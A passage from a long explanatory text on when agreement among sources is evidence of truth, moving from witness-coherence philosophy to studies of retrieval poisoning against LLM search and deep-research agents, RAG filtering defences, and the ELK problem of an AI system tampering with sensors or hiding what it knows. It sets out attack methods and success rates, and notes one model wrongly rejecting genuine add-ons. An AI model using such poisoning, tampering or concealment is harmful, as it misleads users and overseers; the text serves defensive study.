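An error in a map can make honest data look false, as an undiscovered leak would in the pipe example. Robinson describes three photographs whose edges overlap in pairs. They were taken at different times, and the scene changed in between, so no single picture fits all three. Every photograph is genuine. The contradiction comes from the model, which assumes they were taken at the same moment, and more photographs would not resolve it unless the model included time.

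The danger is greater when a system corrects its sensors automatically. Pham, Le and colleagues (2023), in *Sheaf-Theoretic Self-Filtering Network of Low-Cost Sensors for Local Air Quality Monitoring*, estimate the concentration of fine dust from camera counts of passing vehicles and use the estimate to correct cheap dust sensors. The estimate assumes that the dust spreads evenly through a cube whose sides are as long as the recorded stretch of street. At their emission rate of 0.047 grams per kilometre, a thousand motorcycles on a 100-metre stretch produce 4.7 grams of dust, or 4.7 micrograms per cubic metre in a cube of that size. If the dust stays within 20 metres of the ground, the true figure is 23.5. An accurate sensor would then read five times the estimate, and the system would adjust its reading away from the true value.

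An analyst can sometimes distinguish a bad map from bad data by sending a known value through the loop. If a beam known to be 1 metre long comes back as 1.016 metres, one of the conversions is wrong, regardless of who reported the other lengths. For dust in a street, the analyst can do a similar check by placing a reference instrument next to the cheap sensors.

Learning the maps from past data avoids some mistaken assumptions but exposes the maps to poisoning. Hernández and Sánchez-Soto describe the usual approach, which is to choose the maps that minimise the total disagreement in the training data. A consistent pattern of false reports in those data would therefore pass as normal.

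## Agreement among sources and the need for independence

Reports can be consistent with one another and still be false, because one person may have written them all. Philosophers who study testimony have worked out the conditions under which agreement is evidence of truth. These conditions also explain why a few matching web pages can mislead a language model that searches the internet.

### The witness argument

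In 1946 the philosopher C. I. Lewis imagined several unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same detailed story. Each report alone is weak evidence, but Lewis held that their agreement makes the story highly probable, even if it was improbable beforehand. He required that each witness have at least a little credibility alone and that the witnesses not have coordinated. Olsson (2002), in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?*, quotes Lewis's reason for requiring independence, which is that without it, unreliable witnesses could help establish the truth just by agreeing on a story beforehand.

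Laurence BonJour argued in 1985 that agreement among witnesses can be evidence of truth even if none of them is credible individually. He was defending coherentism, the theory that beliefs are justified by how well they fit together. He wrote that if the witnesses are truly independent, enough agreement leaves truth-telling as the only available explanation.

Coherentists need some such link to the facts because, for any coherent set of beliefs, there could be another that is equally coherent and contradicts it. The encyclopedia entry *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* calls this old difficulty the alternative systems objection. An undetectable attack on a power grid exploits the same possibility.

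Michael Huemer proved in 1997 that independence alone does not supply the link. Poston (2021), in *Coherence & Confirmation*, sets out the premises, where W₁ and W₂ mean that the first and second witnesses affirm a claim A:

1. Conditional independence: for someone who already knows whether A is true, one report says nothing about whether the other witness will affirm A. In symbols, P(W₂ | W₁, A) = P(W₂ | A), and the same holds if A is false.
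2. No individual credibility: neither report alone changes the probability of A, so P(A | W₁) = P(A) and P(A | W₂) = P(A).

It follows that P(A | W₁, W₂) = P(A), so the agreement is worth nothing. Conditional independence allows the analyst to multiply the effects of the two reports on the odds of A:

odds after both reports = prior odds × P(W₁ | A)/P(W₁ | not A) × P(W₂ | A)/P(W₂ | not A).

A witness without credibility is as likely to affirm A when A is false as when A is true. The likelihood ratio of its testimony is therefore 1, and a thousand such witnesses would not change the odds of A.

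Olsson extends the result to witnesses who report different things. In his example, Helen says that a robbery suspect has a gun and Peter says that the suspect is a professional criminal. The two claims fit together well, but if neither report is evidence for its own claim, the two reports together are no evidence for the combined story.

One report can make another more likely even when the two are conditionally independent. After hearing Peter mention a gun, an investigator should think it more likely that Helen will mention one, because Peter's report makes it more likely that there is a gun. Conditional independence requires only that the reports be linked through nothing but the facts. Lewis required this independence only on the assumption that the story is false, which Olsson considers too weak. Suppose that two people each say they watched a crime from a window with room for one.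 If the crime happened, at most one of them saw it from there, so the second report counts against the first.

The formula shows how much independence matters. In an example from *Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement*, there are ten suspects and the probability that Smith is the criminal starts at 10 per cent. Suppose each witness accuses Smith with probability 0.8 if Smith is guilty and 0.2 otherwise. One accusation multiplies the odds of guilt by 4 and raises the probability to 31 per cent. Three independent accusations multiply the odds by 64 and raise it to 88 per cent. If two of the three witnesses just repeat the first, the factor stays at 4 and the probability at 31 per cent.

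### Why no measure of coherence tracks truth

The more coherent of two stories is not always the more probable, even when the witnesses are independent and partly credible. Tomoji Shogenji measures the coherence of two claims by P(A and B)/(P(A) × P(B)), which compares the probability that both are true with what it would be if they were unrelated. With six equally likely suspects, the claims of two witnesses who both name Steve have a coherence of (1/6)/(1/36) = 6. If both instead say that it was Steve, Martin or David, the coherence is 2. But if each witness affirms a true claim with probability 0.8 and a false one with probability 0.2, as above, the two testimonies raise the probability of the accusation against Steve to 76 per cent and that of the vaguer claim to 94 per cent, because the vaguer claim was more probable at the start.

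Another measure divides the probability that both claims are true by the probability that at least one is. Olsson tests it on the roll of a die. Two witnesses who both report a one agree perfectly. If 99 witnesses report a one and another reports "one or two", they agree less than perfectly, but their hundred reports are far more convincing than the two.

Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann in 2003, and Olsson in 2005, gave different proofs that the problem affects every measure that depends only on the probabilities of the claims themselves, assuming the witnesses are partly credible and conditionally independent. An example shows why. Three witnesses make one claim each, and the three claims form a story. Three other witnesses tell a rival story in the same way. Each story has a 10 per cent chance of being wholly true. The first also has a 10 per cent chance of containing exactly one false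 claim and an 80 per cent chance of being wholly false. The second has a 50 per cent chance of containing exactly two false claims and a 40 per cent chance of being wholly false.

If the witnesses affirm true claims with probability 0.9 and false ones with probability 0.1, the second story is more likely to be wholly true (94 per cent against 89). If the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, the first story is more likely to be wholly true (25 per cent against 23). A measure calculated from the claims alone ranks the stories the same way in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them.

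Wouter Meijs and Igor Douven replied that coherentists have several ways to avoid the conclusions of these theorems, because each theorem depends on conditions they can question. Shogenji had suggested one change to the conditions, comparing only sets of claims whose individual probabilities have the same product. This rules out the comparison between the two accusations above, and his measure then tracks the probability that all the claims are true. Olsson objects that the measure's calculation includes this product, so holding it fixed also restricts how coherent the claims can be.

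Gregory Wheeler replies that witness models built on conditional independence are a narrow and unrepresentative class, and that agreement within them can still indicate that the witnesses are reliable. Without conditional independence, even BonJour's claim can hold. Suppose two witnesses each affirm A half the time whether or not it is true, but always match when it is true and never match when it is false. Neither report alone is evidence for A, yet two affirmations prove it. An investigator must already know about this link to use it, and an adversary who controls both witnesses would make them match when A is false and differ when it is true.

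Poston accepts Huemer's theorem but not the lesson philosophers usually draw from it. He describes seeing an odd shadow in his son's bedroom, then hearing the two-year-old say something like "snake". Days later, he heard his six-year-old daughter say it in what seemed to be a game. None of these alone changed his opinion, but together they prompted a search, which turned up a snake. On his account, noticing that reports cohere can change how much weight a person gives to each one, whereas the theorem concerns a single fixed set of probabilities. This is a plausible account of how people come to trust a source, and it is also the reaction that someone who forges matching reports hopes to produce.

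### When agreement is too good

Investigators are seldom certain that their witnesses are independent. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that all the accusations against Smith have one author, in which case they count as a single report of the usual reliability. If n witnesses all accuse Smith, the odds of guilt are multiplied by

(0.7 × 0.8ⁿ + 0.3 × 0.8)/(0.7 × 0.2ⁿ + 0.3 × 0.2).

| Witnesses who all agree | Factor if certainly independent | Factor with a 30% chance of one author | Probability that Smith is guilty, given that chance |
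|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 31% |
| 2 | 16 | 7.8 | 46% |
| 3 | 64 | 9.1 | 50% |
| 4 | 256 | 8.6 | 49% |
| 10 | about a million | 5.3 | 37% |

After the third witness, further agreement makes Smith's guilt less probable. Ten independent witnesses would all accuse a guilty Smith only 11 per cent of the time, because each would fail to accuse him one time in five, whereas reports written by a single author would always agree. Ten matching accusations therefore raise the probability of a shared author from 30 to 91 per cent, and the factor by which they multiply the odds of Smith's guilt falls back towards 4, the factor for a single report.

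If the shared author would accuse Smith regardless of the facts, the factor never exceeds 2.3, and ten accusations reduce it to 1.25. Lachlan Gunn and colleagues described the general effect in 2016, with examples from police identity parades, archaeology and cryptographic tests. They found that even a small chance of a shared failure makes high confidence hard to reach.

Disagreement can be reassuring for the same reason. If eight witnesses accuse Smith and two do not, the reports cannot all be copies, and the odds that Smith is guilty rise by a factor of 4⁶, or 4,096. An adversary who understands this can also fabricate a few dissenting reports.

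### False identities and copied reports

One person can easily create many apparent sources online by opening accounts or registering websites. Computer scientists call this a Sybil attack, a term from a 2002 paper by John Douceur. He showed that without a central authority to vouch for identities, an attacker can practically always create more of them, except under unrealistic assumptions about everyone's resources. A system that counts agreeing accounts or websites therefore has to make each identity hard to create or count something else, such as separate publishers.

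Honest witnesses can also copy one another. Olsson mentions a proof by Alvin Goldman that a witness who simply repeats another's claim does not make it more probable. Partial copying weakens the evidence without destroying it, so an analyst needs a way to estimate how much copying occurred.

Shared mistakes are the most useful clue that one source has copied another. In 2009 Xin Luna Dong and colleagues used them to find copying among databases that contradict each other. Suppose that two sources each answer 80 per cent of questions correctly, and that their errors are spread evenly over ten possible wrong answers. If they work independently, they give the same correct answer 64 per cent of the time and the same wrong answer only 0.4 per cent of the time. If one copies every answer from the other, these figures are 80 and 20 per cent. A shared correct answer multiplies the odds of copying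 by 1.25, while a shared mistake multiplies them by 50.

To use this method, the analyst must know or infer the true answers to some of the questions. It is little help against a group of new websites that make a single disputed claim, because they have no record of other mistakes to compare.

### Fabricated agreement in search results

A search agent is a language model that looks up web pages and combines them into an answer. It usually retrieves only a few pages at a time, so an adversary needs to control only some of those to make sources appear to agree. In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) used a test called SearchGEO to measure how well this form of retrieval poisoning works. They gave 13 models 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology. In each attack, they replaced one or three of the ten search results with fake pages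 promoting a particular product or service, then checked whether the model recommended it. They tested each model on 308 cases, 264 of which contained an attack.

Attacks that hid text in a page's code or gave the page a misleading search summary rarely worked. Three other attacks imitated evidence. Forged authority used a single page that seemed to come from an institution. Synthetic consensus used three pages that seemed to come from different kinds of source and supported the same product without citing each other. A citation chain used an apparent authority, a review that cited it and a forum post that cited both. The table gives success rates, and the overall figure covers all the attacks.

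| Model | Overall | Forged authority | Synthetic consensus | Citation chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.4% | 27.3% | 72.7% | 65.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 25.8% | 25.0% | 45.5% | 75.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.2% | 18.2% | 52.3% | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 20.1% | 22.7% | 34.1% | 61.4% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 17.4% | 25.0% | 29.5% | 45.5% |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 14.4% | 13.6% | 29.5% | 40.9% |
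| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.5% | 18.2% | 27.3% | 29.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.1% | 11.4% | 9.1% | 31.8% |
| Grok 4.3 | 7.6% | 6.8% | 9.1% | 29.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 7.2% | 9.1% | 2.3% | 29.5% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 6.4% | 6.8% | 9.1% | 22.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.8% | 0.0% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 13.4% | 14.2% | 24.8% | 37.2% |

The citation chain worked best on average, even though its pages openly depend on one source and a careful reader would give them little more weight than that source alone. Most of the models seem to have treated the citations as further confirmation.

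Chen and colleagues then varied the number of fake pages shown to Gemini 3 Flash. The attack succeeded in 39 per cent of cases with one source, 55 per cent with two distinct sources that agreed, and 77 per cent with three. Each added source multiplied the odds of success by about two or three, much as an independent witness would. Repeating the same institutional page had almost no effect, and neither did changing a page's position in the results. The model apparently discounted visible copies but not fake pages that looked independent.

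The most resistant models resisted in different ways. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often remarked that some results looked coordinated and answered from the others. GPT-5.4 mini searched very little, which suggests that it relied on what it had learned in training. That would explain why, in a smaller test where three fake pages recommended a nonexistent add-on for the software agent OpenClaw, it recommended installing the add-on in all ten cases. Claude rejected every fake, but in eight of ten cases without any attack it also rejected OpenClaw or its genuine add-ons. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek have since released newer models, including Gemini 4, GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, so the table is a better guide to the kinds of failure than to current products.

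Chen and colleagues added a warning to the prompt telling three of the weaker models to scrutinise sources and cross-check claims, but it helped only partly. The attack's overall success rate fell from 31.4 to 24.6 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash, from 20.1 to 12.9 for DeepSeek V4 Flash and from 17.4 to 6.1 for MiniMax M2.7. Cross-checking offers weak protection when the pages available for the check are also fake.

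### Many searches, one page

Deep-research agents issue dozens of searches and write long reports with citations. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, found that the searches often lead back to the same few pages, which may leave the agents exposed to a single false page. They ran 176 questions on 11 topics through three open systems, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, all using GPT-4o mini. Between 17 and 23 per cent of the pages retrieved came from sites where anyone can post, mostly Reddit. One YouTube video turned up for all 11 questions in a group about comparing products.

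The researchers intercepted the search results, without posting anything online, and added about 13 words praising an invented product or business to the summary of one frequently retrieved page. When an agent retrieved that page, its report mentioned the invented product or business 38 to 51 per cent of the time. Across all runs, including those that never retrieved the page, the rate was 22 to 37 per cent. A longer passage at the end of a full Reddit thread made up less than 4 per cent of the text the agent received, but still led to a mention 30 to 53 per cent of the time when retrieved.

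Several searches that return the same page do not provide independent confirmation. The attacker does not have to predict the user's wording, because differently worded questions lead to the same discussion. One page can also reach more than one agent, since STORM and Co-STORM shared 37 recurring pages.

Zhang and colleagues tested defences at three points:

- Blocking eight sites that carry user posts stops the attack on those sites. It lowered the average quality score of Co-STORM's reports only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5, but the researchers think the score misses much of what such posts contribute, and other sites that anyone can edit remain open.
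- Screening for unnatural text failed because the planted text was more fluent than ordinary posts. A filter that removed awkward writing would have kept the fakes and deleted genuine users.
- Comparing finished reports failed too. A poisoned report resembled the clean report on the same question more closely than clean reports on related questions resembled each other.

Running the attack on commercial systems would have polluted the real web, but the citations these systems give suggest that their exposure varies. User posts made up 12.1 per cent of the citations from Gemini Deep Research and 0.4 per cent of those from OpenAI Deep Research.

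One false document can be enough to mislead a research system, even when no other sources have been faked to agree with it. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, gave two open research systems, DeerFlow and WebThinker, documents that argued for a false conclusion. Each system ran with DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen3.5-397B and Intern-S1-Pro. No report reached the false conclusion without false documents, but 54.7 per cent did with one and 61.0 per cent with three. Adding more than three did not raise the rate.

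This seems to conflict with the finding that distinct sources matter, but the documents here imitated research papers from prestigious institutions, so the first may have had most of the effect. Gemini Deep Research behaved more like the search agents, accepting the false conclusion 27 per cent of the time with one document and 54 per cent with three. It was also much more sensitive to apparent authority, with an acceptance rate of 54 per cent when the documents seemed to come from prestigious institutions and 8 per cent when they seemed to come from obscure ones.

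The models running the agents could recognise the falsehoods. Before the experiment, all three of them, along with two other models, had each checked every document with a search engine and judged it misleading. The rate also depended on when the agent received the false document. It was 85.5 per cent when the document arrived just before the agent wrote its report, and 40.5 per cent when it arrived at the start and later research could still contradict it. Zhu and colleagues tested three defences: instructions to verify evidence, a second agent to check the finished report, and both together. These lowered DeerFlow's rates from between 60 and 76 per cent to between 15 and 62 per cent, depending on the model and the defence. The checking agent searched the same mixture of true and false documents, so it could find the original falsehood again and take it as confirmation.

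### Defences that trust the majority

Other researchers try to remove false passages before the model reads them, usually assuming that most of the retrieved passages are genuine. *RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate language model to represent each passage as a list of numbers, which records how that model's internal state changes when it reads the passage together with the question. After subtracting the average change, which mostly reflects the shared topic, the program finds the geometric median of the lists. It discards passages far from that median or from their nearest neighbours, and keeps at most half of the passages.

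Quan and colleagues prove that the defence keeps only honest passages if fewer than half are false, the honest ones lie close together, and the false ones lie far enough from them. The guarantee does not cover a false passage that the separate model fails to distinguish from an honest one. In tests with one false passage among ten, the attacker's answer appeared 3 to 11 per cent of the time with the defence and 24 to 65 per cent without it. The defence also reduced accuracy on ordinary questions, in one case from 86 to 72 per cent.

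With two false passages, the attack succeeded less than 14 per cent of the time. With four or more, the system gave the attacker's answer more often than the correct one. Four is a minority of ten, so the defence failed before the false passages reached the limit of one half, presumably because they had formed a cluster of their own. The answers were written by Mistral-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, small models that are now several generations old.

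RobustRAG, an earlier system, has the model answer from each passage separately and keeps the keywords that enough of the answers share. Each false passage then affects only one vote, as in the defence that splits training data among several models. In a small test, Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026), in *TRIS*, found that a well-tuned version cut the attack success rate to between 3 and 7 per cent but needed more than 30 model calls per question.

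Their own system, TRIS, combines three filters. One groups the passages by meaning and keeps the largest group, another removes passages that open by repeating the question, and an optional third uses a language model to check whether a passage contradicts the model's internal knowledge. With 50 retrieved passages, five false ones per question and GPT-3.5 Turbo writing the answers, the first two filters reduced the attack's success rate on one set of questions from 67 to 3 per cent. Most of the reduction came from the filter for repeated questions, which alone lowered the rate to 4 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for keeping the largest group alone.

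An attacker can evade the repetition filter by rewording the question, and the false passages still rank almost as high. Rewording raised the attack's success rate to 32 per cent, and checking against the model's own knowledge reduced it to 15 per cent. The attacker did not write this knowledge, unless someone poisoned the training data, but it covers only what the model has learned. In a test on ten recent events outside this knowledge, the check abstained every time, so only the other filters applied.

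Bin Munir and colleagues also tried retrieving only five passages, and the attack succeeded 85 to 93 per cent of the time. They attribute this to the grouping step, which is unreliable with so few passages. Another likely cause is that five false passages, written to rank highly, can fill all five places. If the filters then reject all five, TRIS gives the model the unfiltered passages, which would all be false, whereas it would be safer to decline to answer.

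A system whose retrieved passages are mostly false needs trusted data from elsewhere, as with any false majority. An adversary can reach a majority more easily here than in most of the settings considered so far, because it only has to outnumber honest pages among the ten or so that the search engine returns for one question, rather than across the whole web.

### Coordinated campaigns

Adversaries already use these methods outside the laboratory. After Zhang and colleagues released a draft of their study, moderators of online medical supplement forums reported that people were planting posts there to influence chatbots, and tightened their rules. The researchers then simulated such an attack with 460 questions adapted from these forums. Altering one search result led Co-STORM to recommend a nonexistent compound in 10 per cent of its reports. Planted text can also survive for a long time.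 On Chinese Wikipedia, one editor wrote hundreds of false articles about Russian history that went undiscovered for more than a decade, until 2022.

Pravda, the best-known network of coordinated sites, republishes pro-Russian material in many languages. Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign interference online, described 193 Pravda sites in February 2024. The sites have few human readers, and some analysts suspect they are meant for search engines and language models. They mostly copy Russian state media and Telegram channels, so agreement among them adds almost no evidence for a claim.

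Estimates of the network's influence on chatbots differ widely. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, on false stories that the network had spread. It reported in March 2025 that they repeated the stories about a third of the time. Later that year, Maxim Alyukov and colleagues tested ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Copilot and Grok-2, which have all since been replaced by newer versions. Only 5 per cent of the answers repeated disinformation, and 8 per cent referred to Pravda sites.

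The choice of questions explains part of the gap, since NewsGuard worded some of its prompts as if the false story were true and in others asked the chatbot to write an article promoting it. Alyukov and colleagues found that references to the network appeared mainly when reliable outlets had written little on the subject. On such subjects, a few dozen copies of one article can make up most of what a search returns.

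## Is a fully consistent falsehood hard to build?

Copying one article onto a hundred websites makes the websites agree, but it changes nothing else. If the article says that a factory burned down, anyone can still look for the factory, the fire brigade's log or the insurance claim. Even a thorough inquiry may not expose a lie, because the result depends on which traces the inquirer can examine and what the liar knows about the inquiry.

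### The entanglement argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and artificial intelligence, argued in *Entangled Truths, Contagious Lies* (2008) that causes connect facts so tightly that one lie often requires others. In his example, someone claims to have been on a business trip to negotiate with a major client. The questioner offers to call the boss and say thanks, so the liar has to invent a reason why the boss cannot come to the phone. The argument has four steps:

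1. Every fact leaves many traces, such as documents, memories and physical effects.
2. If a claim is false, some of these traces conflict with it.
3. A forger cannot know about all the traces, let alone alter them.
4. A sufficiently thorough inquirer will therefore find a conflict.

Yudkowsky does not fully accept the last step. He writes that some lies are never uncovered, and claims only that liars underestimate the risk.

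The argument does apply to the attack on the water plant that is undetectable from the meters alone, in which meters A and C falsely read 16 and 36. The first company has to account for an extra 6 litres a second, or about 518 cubic metres a day. That water never left its reservoir, and its pumps used no electricity to move it. Comparing the meter readings with the reservoir level or the pumps' electricity use could therefore reveal the attack.

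Checking more traces helps a great deal if the forger's oversights are scattered at random. If the forger has overlooked one trace in twenty, an inquirer who checks ten traces finds a conflict 40 per cent of the time, and one who checks sixty finds a conflict 95 per cent of the time. But true stories also produce conflicts, because honest records contain mistakes. If one honest record in a hundred is wrong, sixty checks turn up at least one conflict 45 per cent of the time. A single conflict therefore proves little, and the inquirer has to compare the number found with the number that honest error would produce. In this example, sixty checks would find an average of three conflicts in the forgery and 0.6 in a true story.

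### Where the argument fails

Many traces are too faint to read. Yudkowsky calculates that a penny on Earth accelerates the Moon by about 4.5 × 10⁻³¹ metres per second squared, and says no astronomer could use this to tell whether the penny had landed heads or tails. Paper records and memories are easier to read, but people destroy records and forget what happened.

Other traces survive but fit the lie as well as the truth. In *Dark Side Epistemology*, a follow-up essay, Yudkowsky imagines someone who picks up a pebble from a driveway and tells a geologist that it came from a beach. He expected the geologist to notice, but a real geologist then pointed out that most driveway pebbles do come from beaches. Nobody could tell the difference, although a pebble from a mountain would look wrong. A trace can expose a lie only if it would have looked different had the lie been true. Yudkowsky took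 the correction as support for his view that people without expert knowledge can't judge which lies are safe, but it also shows that a liar can be safe by luck.

Readers of the earlier essay raised a similar objection to his claim that a single pebble reveals the laws of physics. One pointed out that electromagnetic forces hold a pebble together and that gravity is negligible by comparison. An almost identical pebble could exist under a very different law of gravity, so studying a pebble would not show which law was true.

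An investigator also sees only the traces that somebody collects. Another reader observed that blatant lies often succeed because hardly anyone checks them. Checking can take more effort than the dispute justifies. For example, nobody would survey a reservoir to settle a disputed bill of ten pounds.

The argument fails against a forger who knows which checks to expect. If the inquirer always checks the same sixty traces, the forger has to falsify only those sixty. The chance of discovery then falls from 95 per cent to zero, even though thousands of other traces still contradict the lie.

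Vagueness protects a liar too. A claim to have met a named client at a certain hotel on Tuesday could conflict with the hotel's register, the train ticket and the client's memory. A claim to have held confidential negotiations conflicts with almost nothing, which is why the liar in Yudkowsky's dialogue retreats to it. But vague claims achieve less. A buyer won't pay for "somewhat more water than usual", so an inquirer who can insist on details before acting forces the liar to risk being contradicted.

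Finally, a liar who cannot alter the traces may attack the rules that connect them to the facts, as an attacker does by poisoning a measurement model. Yudkowsky's *Dark Side Epistemology* gives the example of creationists. Almost every feature of an organism conflicts with the claim that someone designed it, so they misrepresent the theory of evolution and then the standards of scientific evidence.

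### A vault whose cameras all show the diamond

The entanglement argument assumes that the inquirer understands the world at least as well as the forger. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, consider a case where the inquirer understands less. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what a camera will show after any sequence of actions. The system carries out a sequence whose forecast video looks good to human judges.

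Many of these sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One of them might replace the diamond with a fake, or make the camera show a diamond that is no longer there. The search selects sequences that produce a good video, so it can find one like this even if nobody intended to deceive.

But to forecast the video correctly, the predictor must somehow represent what really happens in the room. Christiano and colleagues therefore ask whether developers could train a "reporter", an extra part of the model that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. The obvious method is to train it on simple cases where people are sure of the answer.

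Two very different reporters would do perfectly in that training. The direct translator converts the predictor's representation of the room into human terms and reports what is true. The human simulator uses only the actions and the predicted video to work out what a person who saw them would believe, and reports that.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
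|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters | The diamond | Safe | Safe |
| A thief takes the diamond in plain view | An empty pedestal | Stolen | Stolen |
| A thief hides the theft behind a crude picture | Obviously a picture | Stolen | Stolen |
| A thief feeds the camera a perfect fake | The diamond | Stolen | Safe |

People can supply correct answers only for the first three rows, where their beliefs are true. The two reporters agree on those rows, so no amount of such data distinguishes them. If people occasionally make mistakes, the data favour the human simulator, because it reproduces those mistakes.

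Two different states of the vault produce the same observations, as with an attack of the form Hc on a power grid. In the vault case, however, the predictor contains information about the true state, and the problem is to extract it without already knowing what that state is.

### Extra sensors and consistent answers

The vault's owner could install more cameras and point them at each other. Christiano and colleagues think this is sensible but do not want to depend on it. A capable enough system might defeat any number of sensors, and the owner would be in an arms race with the system that is supposed to protect the diamond.

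Another proposal is to have a person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then record what really happened. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9, while an observer thinks only of numbers 12, 17 and 90 and notices nothing. A reporter that copies this observer would give wrong answers in training, but one that copies a more careful observer, who checks all hundred, would pass. That second reporter would still miss an attack that exploits a physical effect unknown to any human.

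One idea in the Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* (ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge) is to hold out some sensors. The developers never have the predictor forecast these sensors' readings, but show them to the people who label the training data, who may then notice tampering that the main camera missed. The counterexample is a human simulator that works out where the extra sensors are, predicts all their readings, and reports what a person who saw everything would believe. It may detect the sensors or infer their positions from the developers' habits. When in doubt, it can assume that a sensor exists.

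Another idea is to train a model to predict the reading of any sensor the developers might have installed, and then query it about sensors they did not install. But the model learns only from real sensors, so its training does not determine its predictions for imaginary ones. And if the system tampers with every sensor it finds, an accurate prediction for an imaginary sensor may be the false reading that sensor would have given after being tampered with.

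Investigators could also run new experiments afterwards, perhaps designed by another AI. But the tampering may have disabled the equipment they need, or the experiment may itself tamper with the vault and create false evidence of a problem. To allow for such false evidence, they might treat a vault as suspicious only if a short experiment makes it look wrong. This rule can make a vault look safer the more it has been tampered with. The Alignment Research Center describes a case in which 10N + 100 steps of tampering take N steps to undo. Tampering that took 200 steps can then be exposed in 10, but tampering that took 3,100 steps needs 300, which is longer than it would take to create false evidence in an untouched vault.

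Another check is to compare answers for consistency. Suppose two scenes are nearly identical, but the tampering is obvious in one and hidden in the other. A human simulator would report tampering only in the first, and a person who compared the two answers might become suspicious. Christiano and colleagues reply that training against such comparisons would reward a reporter for answers that look consistent to humans, and dishonest answers may look consistent too. If only honest answers did, consistency alone would be enough to determine the truth, but in practice people also rely on a preference for simple explanations. A dishonest strategy that passed these comparisons would be a serious threat only if it were also easier to compute than honest translation. Christiano and colleagues suspect that it sometimes would be, but call their argument far from watertight.

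A prize competition run by the Alignment Research Center produced more refined versions of this check, with 197 proposals and 32 prizes according to its *ELK prize results*. One winning proposal required answers to change gradually when the world does. For example, in a series of thefts, a screen showing a false picture goes up in front of the camera in one second, then half a second, then a quarter. Eventually the screen goes up between two frames, and the camera doesn't record it going up. The human simulator's answer then switches abruptly from "stolen" to "safe", though the events in the room are almost the same as in the previous theft. The counterexample is a predictor that stores its knowledge as sentences. Inserting the word "not" is a small change to a sentence but describes a large change in the world, so honest answers would also change abruptly.

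Other entrants proposed rewarding the reporter if a second AI found its answers useful. A dishonest reporter could then hide a code in its answers to questions that people cannot check. Requiring the answers to be consistent makes this harder, but some facts are unrelated to the others. The Alignment Research Center gives the example of events on the far side of the Moon, about which a reporter could say anything without contradicting its other answers.

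These counterexamples describe failures that could happen, but the Alignment Research Center does not estimate how likely they are. A check with a known counterexample is not guaranteed to work on every possible system, but it may still work on most real ones.

### Tests on measurement tampering

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) turned the vault problem into an experiment. In each of its four datasets, several measurements indicate whether an outcome occurred, but they may have been tampered with. The measurements are always right in the "trusted" part of each dataset, while the "untrusted" part includes fake positives, cases where every measurement is positive although the outcome did not occur. A detector has to separate these from real positives without seeing the true answers for the untrusted part.

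| Dataset | Question | Measurements | Result in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Does a short program leave a "diamond" object in a list? | Three printed properties of the list | Four methods beat simple baselines |
| Generated stories | Does an AI in a story really reach its profit target? | Three checks by an auditor | The best method beat the baselines but was far from perfect |
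| Text properties | Does a text meet a certain condition? | Three features of a rewritten version | The best method beat the baselines but was well short of the ceiling |
| Function correctness | Does a program do what its description requires? | Five to ten test cases | No method clearly beat the baselines |

The most successful method overall uses failed attempts at tampering. In the untrusted part of the diamond data, 10 per cent of the examples are fake positives, and another 15 per cent have measurements that disagree, for instance because the program faked the diamond's shine but not its hardness. Roger and colleagues trained a simple classifier on a language model's internal activity to recognise these inconsistent cases. The classifier also flagged many of the fake positives, in which all the measurements agree, apparently because successful and failed tampering produce similar activity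 inside the model.

The two datasets with the weakest results contain no strong evidence from failed attempts. This fits the explanation, although the function dataset was also hard for other reasons, since the models could barely predict the test results.

Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, repeated two of the tests. They paired real and fake positives at random and measured how often the detector rated the real one as more genuine. The method based on inconsistent measurements scored 98.5 per cent on the diamond data and 96.1 per cent on the stories, compared with 95 and 86 per cent in the original study. They did not improve the method and suspect the gain came from details of training, such as random starting values.

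The paper's own method, ACE, doesn't need failed forgeries. It trains two classifiers to agree on the trusted examples and disagree on some of the untrusted ones. This tends to separate "all the measurements are positive" from "the diamond is there". ACE came within one percentage point of the best score on the diamond data without using any untrusted measurements, so it might work against a forger who never leaves a failed forgery behind.

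In these benchmarks, the researchers planted the fakes themselves, and the language models in the two repeated tests had about a billion parameters or fewer. Later researchers have studied models that conceal something. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to hint at a secret word without saying it, then recovered the word both by questioning the model and by examining its internal activity. In a second study, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, the team trained models to use a fact, such as the user's sex, while denying they knew it. The most effective way to extract the fact was to write the opening words of the model's answer and let it continue.

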